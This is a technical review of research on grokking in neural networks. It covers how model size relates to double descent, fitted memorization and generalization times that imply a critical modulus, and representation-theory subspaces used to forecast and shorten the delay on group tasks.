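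The work on model size began in March 2023, when Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the two phenomena have the same cause. In double descent, test error falls, rises as the network begins to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Earlier researchers had found this pattern both by training one network for longer and by comparing networks of increasing size.

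In their model, a network is a collection of patterns, which are different ways of classifying examples. The share of training examples that a pattern gets right grows along an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = c / (1 + e^(−r(t − b)))

Here t is the number of training steps, c is the highest share the pattern can reach, r is how fast it develops and b is the step at which it reaches half of c. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so with two patterns the training accuracy is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

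Suppose pattern 1 memorizes and has reached p₁ = 1, while pattern 2 generalizes but develops slowly. Training accuracy is then 100% regardless of p₂. If memorizing never helps on test examples and training favours pattern 2 wherever it works, test accuracy equals p₂, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises. Adding a third pattern, a quickly learned rule of thumb, produces double descent.

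With several adjustable constants for each pattern, the model can reproduce many curves, so these matches are fits to known results rather than predictions. The same is true of the explanation for a small early bump in test accuracy on modular division. Davies and colleagues attribute the bump to the network first learning that 0 divided by any nonzero number is 0, which covers 96 of the 9,312 pairs modulo 97. Power and colleagues had already published the bump without remarking on it.

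Davies and colleagues predicted that patterns also develop with model size, so grokking should appear across networks of different sizes given the same amount of training. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, with a very small λ of 0.00001. As width increased, the test loss first fell, then rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training data, and fell again in the widest networks. Test accuracy caught up with training accuracy only at larger widths. They called this model-wise grokking and said they were the first to demonstrate it.

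The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the model doesn't imply that size acts like training time. Davies and colleagues assumed this separately, and had reason to, because double descent occurs with both model size and training time. The experiment could have contradicted their prediction, since larger networks might have memorized more easily and never generalized. But a simpler explanation for the result is that larger networks just need fewer steps to generalize, so after a fixed number of steps they have generalized while smaller ones are still memorizing. The prediction was also vague, because it didn't specify the width at which test accuracy should rise.

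### Two speeds and a critical modulus

Song and Ye (2026), in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, replaced fast and slow patterns with two measurable times. They published the paper in May and revised it heavily in November under the title *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Their networks are two-layer transformers that learn division modulo a prime p from half of the table, with λ = 1 and batches of 512 examples.

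The generalization time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% validation accuracy on division. The memorization time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels that carry the same amount of information. For p = 113, half of the table is 6,328 pairs. Each label takes about 6.85 bits, because the network chooses among 113 numbers and two symbols, so there are about 43,300 bits to memorize.

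Song and Ye propose that a network groks if it memorizes faster than it generalizes. A small network takes so long to memorize that it learns the rule first, and its training and test accuracy rise together. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had already reported that very small networks don't grok, so that part of the proposal fits a known result.

A rival idea was that grokking begins as soon as a network has enough capacity to store the training labels. Song and Ye estimated this capacity by training small networks on increasing numbers of random labels until they could store no more. Their estimate was 2.16 bits per parameter in the May version of their paper and 0.785 in the November version. By the November estimate, about 55,000 parameters would be enough to store the training labels for p = 113. Networks somewhat larger than that still generalized immediately, which counts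 against the idea.

They then fitted a formula for each time to runs on the ten primes from 97 to 139. With K for the number of bits to memorize and M for the number of parameters, their fits amount to

T_mem ≈ B × e^(19.7 K/M)

T_gen ≈ A × p^(−0.45) × M^(−1.11)

where A and B are constants. As M grows, T_mem drops quickly at first but never below B, while T_gen keeps falling. Memorizing is therefore the faster process only in a middle range of sizes. A larger p adds bits to memorize and slightly shortens the time to generalize, so this range narrows. It shrinks to a single size, about 1.84 million parameters, at p* = 167.89.

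p* is a modulus, not a model size. For moduli above p*, the fitted formulas imply that networks of every size generalize before they can memorize, so none should grok when trained on half of the table. Resampling the ten primes gives an interval for p* from about 149 to 193.

Song and Ye calibrated the five constants in the two formulas on data, and p* follows from them without further adjustment. But p* is a long extrapolation, because the labels would take up at least 22% of the estimated capacity in the networks used for the fit and only 7% at p*. The fit for T_mem also leaves out 966 runs that did not finish memorizing within 5,000 epochs, more than the 674 it includes.

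### Measurements above the critical modulus

Song and Ye count a model size as grokking only if validation accuracy lags training accuracy in all ten runs with different random seeds. By this standard, no size they tried grokked at p = 193, 197 or 199, as the formulas imply. But three sizes grokked at 173, one at 181 and one at 191, contrary to the formulas. These three values of p fall within the interval for p*, though 191 is close to its upper end.

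The model size at which grokking begins grows steadily over the ten original primes, and extending that trend to p = 197 puts it at about 810,000 parameters. None of the 18 sizes tested at p = 197, from 110,000 to about 10 million parameters, grokked. The calculation of a closing range therefore did better than extrapolating the trend, at least on this criterion.

A separate study measured both times directly at eleven larger primes, with five seeds for each size. Model sizes in the table are in millions of parameters, converted from the logarithms Song and Ye report.

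| Modulus p | T_mem = T_gen by the fitted formulas | T_mem = T_gen as measured | Smallest size that grokked in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 151 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 157 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 163 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 167 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 173 | none | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 179 | none | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 181 | none | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 191 | none | 10 | 4.3 |
| 193 | none | 7.6 | not identifiable |
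| 197 | none | 12 | 3.3 |

For primes up to 167, the formulas are within 24% of the measured crossing points, which is good for an extrapolation. From 173 onwards they predict no crossing, but the measured times still cross at every prime, and Song and Ye call these cases extrapolation failures. At 197 the crossing point is uncertain, at about 12 million parameters, just beyond the largest network in the ten-seed search. The absence of grokking there matches the forecast, but the explanation based on the formulas does not hold up.

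A network size counts as grokking here only if validation accuracy lags in every run, even briefly. At p = 113, a size of about 138,000 parameters counts because the lag was at least two epochs in every run, although two epochs are only 26 optimization steps. At p = 197, one size had delays of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs and does not count. In the five-seed runs at p = 149, the widest networks had an average delay of 36 epochs but don't count because at least one run had no delay. The forecast concerns the size at which a delay no longer appears in every run, and it has little to do with the delays of thousands of epochs that made grokking famous.

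The formulas also imply that grokking should return at p = 197 if the training set shrinks. It did, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. The prediction was correct but unsurprising, because Power and colleagues had shown in 2022 that the delay typically appears when training data are scarce.

Within the original ten primes, theory matches measurement mainly in ranking. The measured crossing point and the onset of grokking have a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking begins at a size about 32% smaller than the crossing. The comparison is not an independent test, since Song and Ye take T_gen and the delay from the same validation curves. In the November version they describe it as a diagnostic, and using it requires training networks on the task first.

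They also backed away from a claim about other settings. The May version reported that the account held within each setting when they varied weight decay, learning rate, starting scale, training fraction, depth and task. In November, after adopting stricter rules for unfinished runs, they could compare crossing and onset in only 2 of 25 combinations of depth and prime, and in 6 of 25 for the learning rate. The result for training fraction held up best, with 14 of 25 combinations usable and a rank correlation of 0.98.

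Song and Ye label their comparisons at larger primes retrospective, and p* comes from a revised fit. The closest they come to a strict forecast is at p = 199, where they fixed all 19 sizes before collecting any runs and left the formulas unchanged, though they had already seen the result at 197. They repeated some runs on different hardware with nearly identical results, but no other group seems to have tested the critical modulus.

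### Calculating the features in advance

Jeong and colleagues try to forecast where training will end on tasks built on groups, such as combining two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network's embedding table has one row for each rearrangement, so each column is a list of 120 numbers, or a point in a 120-dimensional space.

Representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups by matrices, splits this space into blocks that the group operation never mixes. For the rearrangements of five objects there are seven blocks, with 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions. A projector, which is a table of 120 × 120 numbers, picks out the part of an embedding that lies in a given block. For one of the two blocks with 16 dimensions, the textbook formula for the entry belonging to rearrangements g and h is

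(4/120) × (F − 1)

where F is the number of objects that stay in place under g⁻¹h, the rearrangement that turns g into h. The entry is 0.133 if g and h are the same, since F = 5, and 0.067 if they differ by a single swap, since F = 3. None of this requires a network.

Some blocks cannot support the task. For example, the one-dimensional sign block records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. A network that uses only this block cannot distinguish between the 60 rearrangements with the same parity, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 in 60. The smallest blocks that distinguish all 120 rearrangements are the two with 16 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues prove that the subspace a network needs, which they call the "right subspace", is unique apart from ties like the one between these two blocks.

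A network's alignment is the share of its embedding's squared size that lies in the right subspace. For random starting weights, this is about 16/120, or 0.133. The hypothesis is that the delay before generalization is the time training takes to find that subspace, so a network that starts with higher alignment should generalize sooner.

Confining the embeddings to the right subspace from the start reduced the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150, a factor of 427. Across five random splits of the table into training and test pairs, the median ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000 steps with ordinary training and stayed at 150 with the right subspace. The effect also appeared on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to twelve layers.

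### The controls

A network with a 16-dimensional embedding has less room to memorize, so the speedup could come from the restriction itself. The controls make this unlikely:

- A random subspace of matching size left the network unable even to fit its training set.
- Forcing the embedding to have a low rank, without choosing the directions, gave no speedup.
- Half of the right block never led to grokking.
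- The 16 strongest directions of a network that had already grokked led to grokking, but accuracy stalled at 97%.
- Projecting the embeddings into the right subspace only once, at the start, was enough.

The most informative control rotated the starting embeddings partway toward either the correct subspace or a random subspace of the same rank. Greater alignment with the correct subspace led to earlier grokking. In a set of runs that varied the noise and weight decay, doubling this starting alignment cut the number of steps before grokking by a factor of 5 to 6. Rotating toward the random subspace made no detectable difference. Because the rotations differed only in direction, this is evidence that the direction matters.

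Jeong and colleagues also intervened during training. Rotating the embeddings toward the right subspace at step 5,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2, with a shorter delay in all five runs, while restarting without a rotation changed nothing. At step 30,000, the same rotation shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4. Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.1, which is hard to reconcile with random wandering.

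Jeong and colleagues also forecast what happens when the network cannot use the right subspace. Across 163 combinations of group, task and permitted blocks, accuracy levelled off on average within 3% of a ceiling they had calculated in advance. With only the sign block and other inadequate blocks available, all ten networks answered exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs correctly, close to 1 in 60. These forecasts are very precise, but a theorem guarantees that no network can exceed the ceiling. They concede that the results therefore confirm the ceiling and not the claim that the delay is a search.

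### What the subspace account missed

Rotating the embeddings away from the right subspace should have lengthened the delay, but it did not. Training undid the rotation within 1,400 steps, and Jeong and colleagues do not know why. The final embeddings had a median alignment of 0.905, but eight of the twenty ordinary runs ended with alignments between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalized fully. A network apparently needs to get close enough to the right subspace, but the theory does not specify how close that is in ordinary training.

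The theory also does not predict which of two tied blocks a network will use, or explain why all twenty runs used the same one. But a starting alignment of 0.18 with the other block switched the outcome in all ten runs.

Jeong and colleagues registered five possible formulas for the relation between alignment and delay in advance, which guards against choosing a convenient one afterwards. They fitted the exponent in the formula they settled on to the data, and it was 3.2 on one set of random seeds and 4.4 on another. They can forecast that better initial alignment shortens the delay, and the general shape of the curve, but not how many steps a new set of runs will take.

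The delay also depended on the optimizer. With AdamW on small batches, or with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, ordinary networks memorized and generalized almost together. The right subspace still brought generalization forward by factors of 74 and 22, but there was no longer a plateau. Small batches made the search about forty times faster in epochs and memorization about three times slower. This agrees well with Song and Ye's account, in which a delay appears only when memorization is the faster process, and it may be why their small-batch runs show such short delays.

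### How much the forecast assumes

Filling in the projector requires knowing g⁻¹h for every pair of rearrangements, and therefore the whole group table. The network trains on 40% of that table and is tested on the rest, so confining the embeddings to the right subspace gives it information from the test answers. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it oracle information, and present the method as a tool for studying the delay, not for speeding up training. The comparison with seven published acceleration methods, which were between ten and a thousand or more times slower, is therefore unfair.

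The projector supplies the part of the solution that ordinary training seems to spend most of its time finding, though the network still has to learn how to combine two embeddings into an answer. Given this, almost any theory in which useful features come late would have predicted a large speedup. Kumar and colleagues had already removed a delay in 2023 by starting the weights closer to the solution, and Jeong and colleagues cite work from 2025 that speeds up grokking by copying embeddings from a weaker network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues tied the good range of weight norms to the quality of the representation, so their account is also consistent with the speedup.

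The block that all twenty networks learned was also already known from work in 2024 and 2025, in which other researchers examined the internals of trained networks. For addition modulo 113, the corresponding subspaces are the planes of cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier. The calculation also predicts the outcome less specifically in that case, because any of 56 frequencies gives a plane that distinguishes all the numbers.

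The rotation results are harder for rival theories to explain. A theory that considers only the size of the weights gives no reason for the direction of a rotation to matter, and one based on random wandering gives little reason for a nudge to help more at step 5,000 than at step 30,000. The hypothesis implied the direction of both effects, and either prediction could have failed. The theory and experiments appeared together in November 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the experiments.

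The calculation also works only for tasks whose group structure the network receives directly, as separate symbols. When the inputs pass through an ordinary encoder first, Jeong and colleagues find that the projector is no better than a random subspace of the same size. Tasks without algebraic structure, such as recognizing digits, have no correct subspace to calculate.
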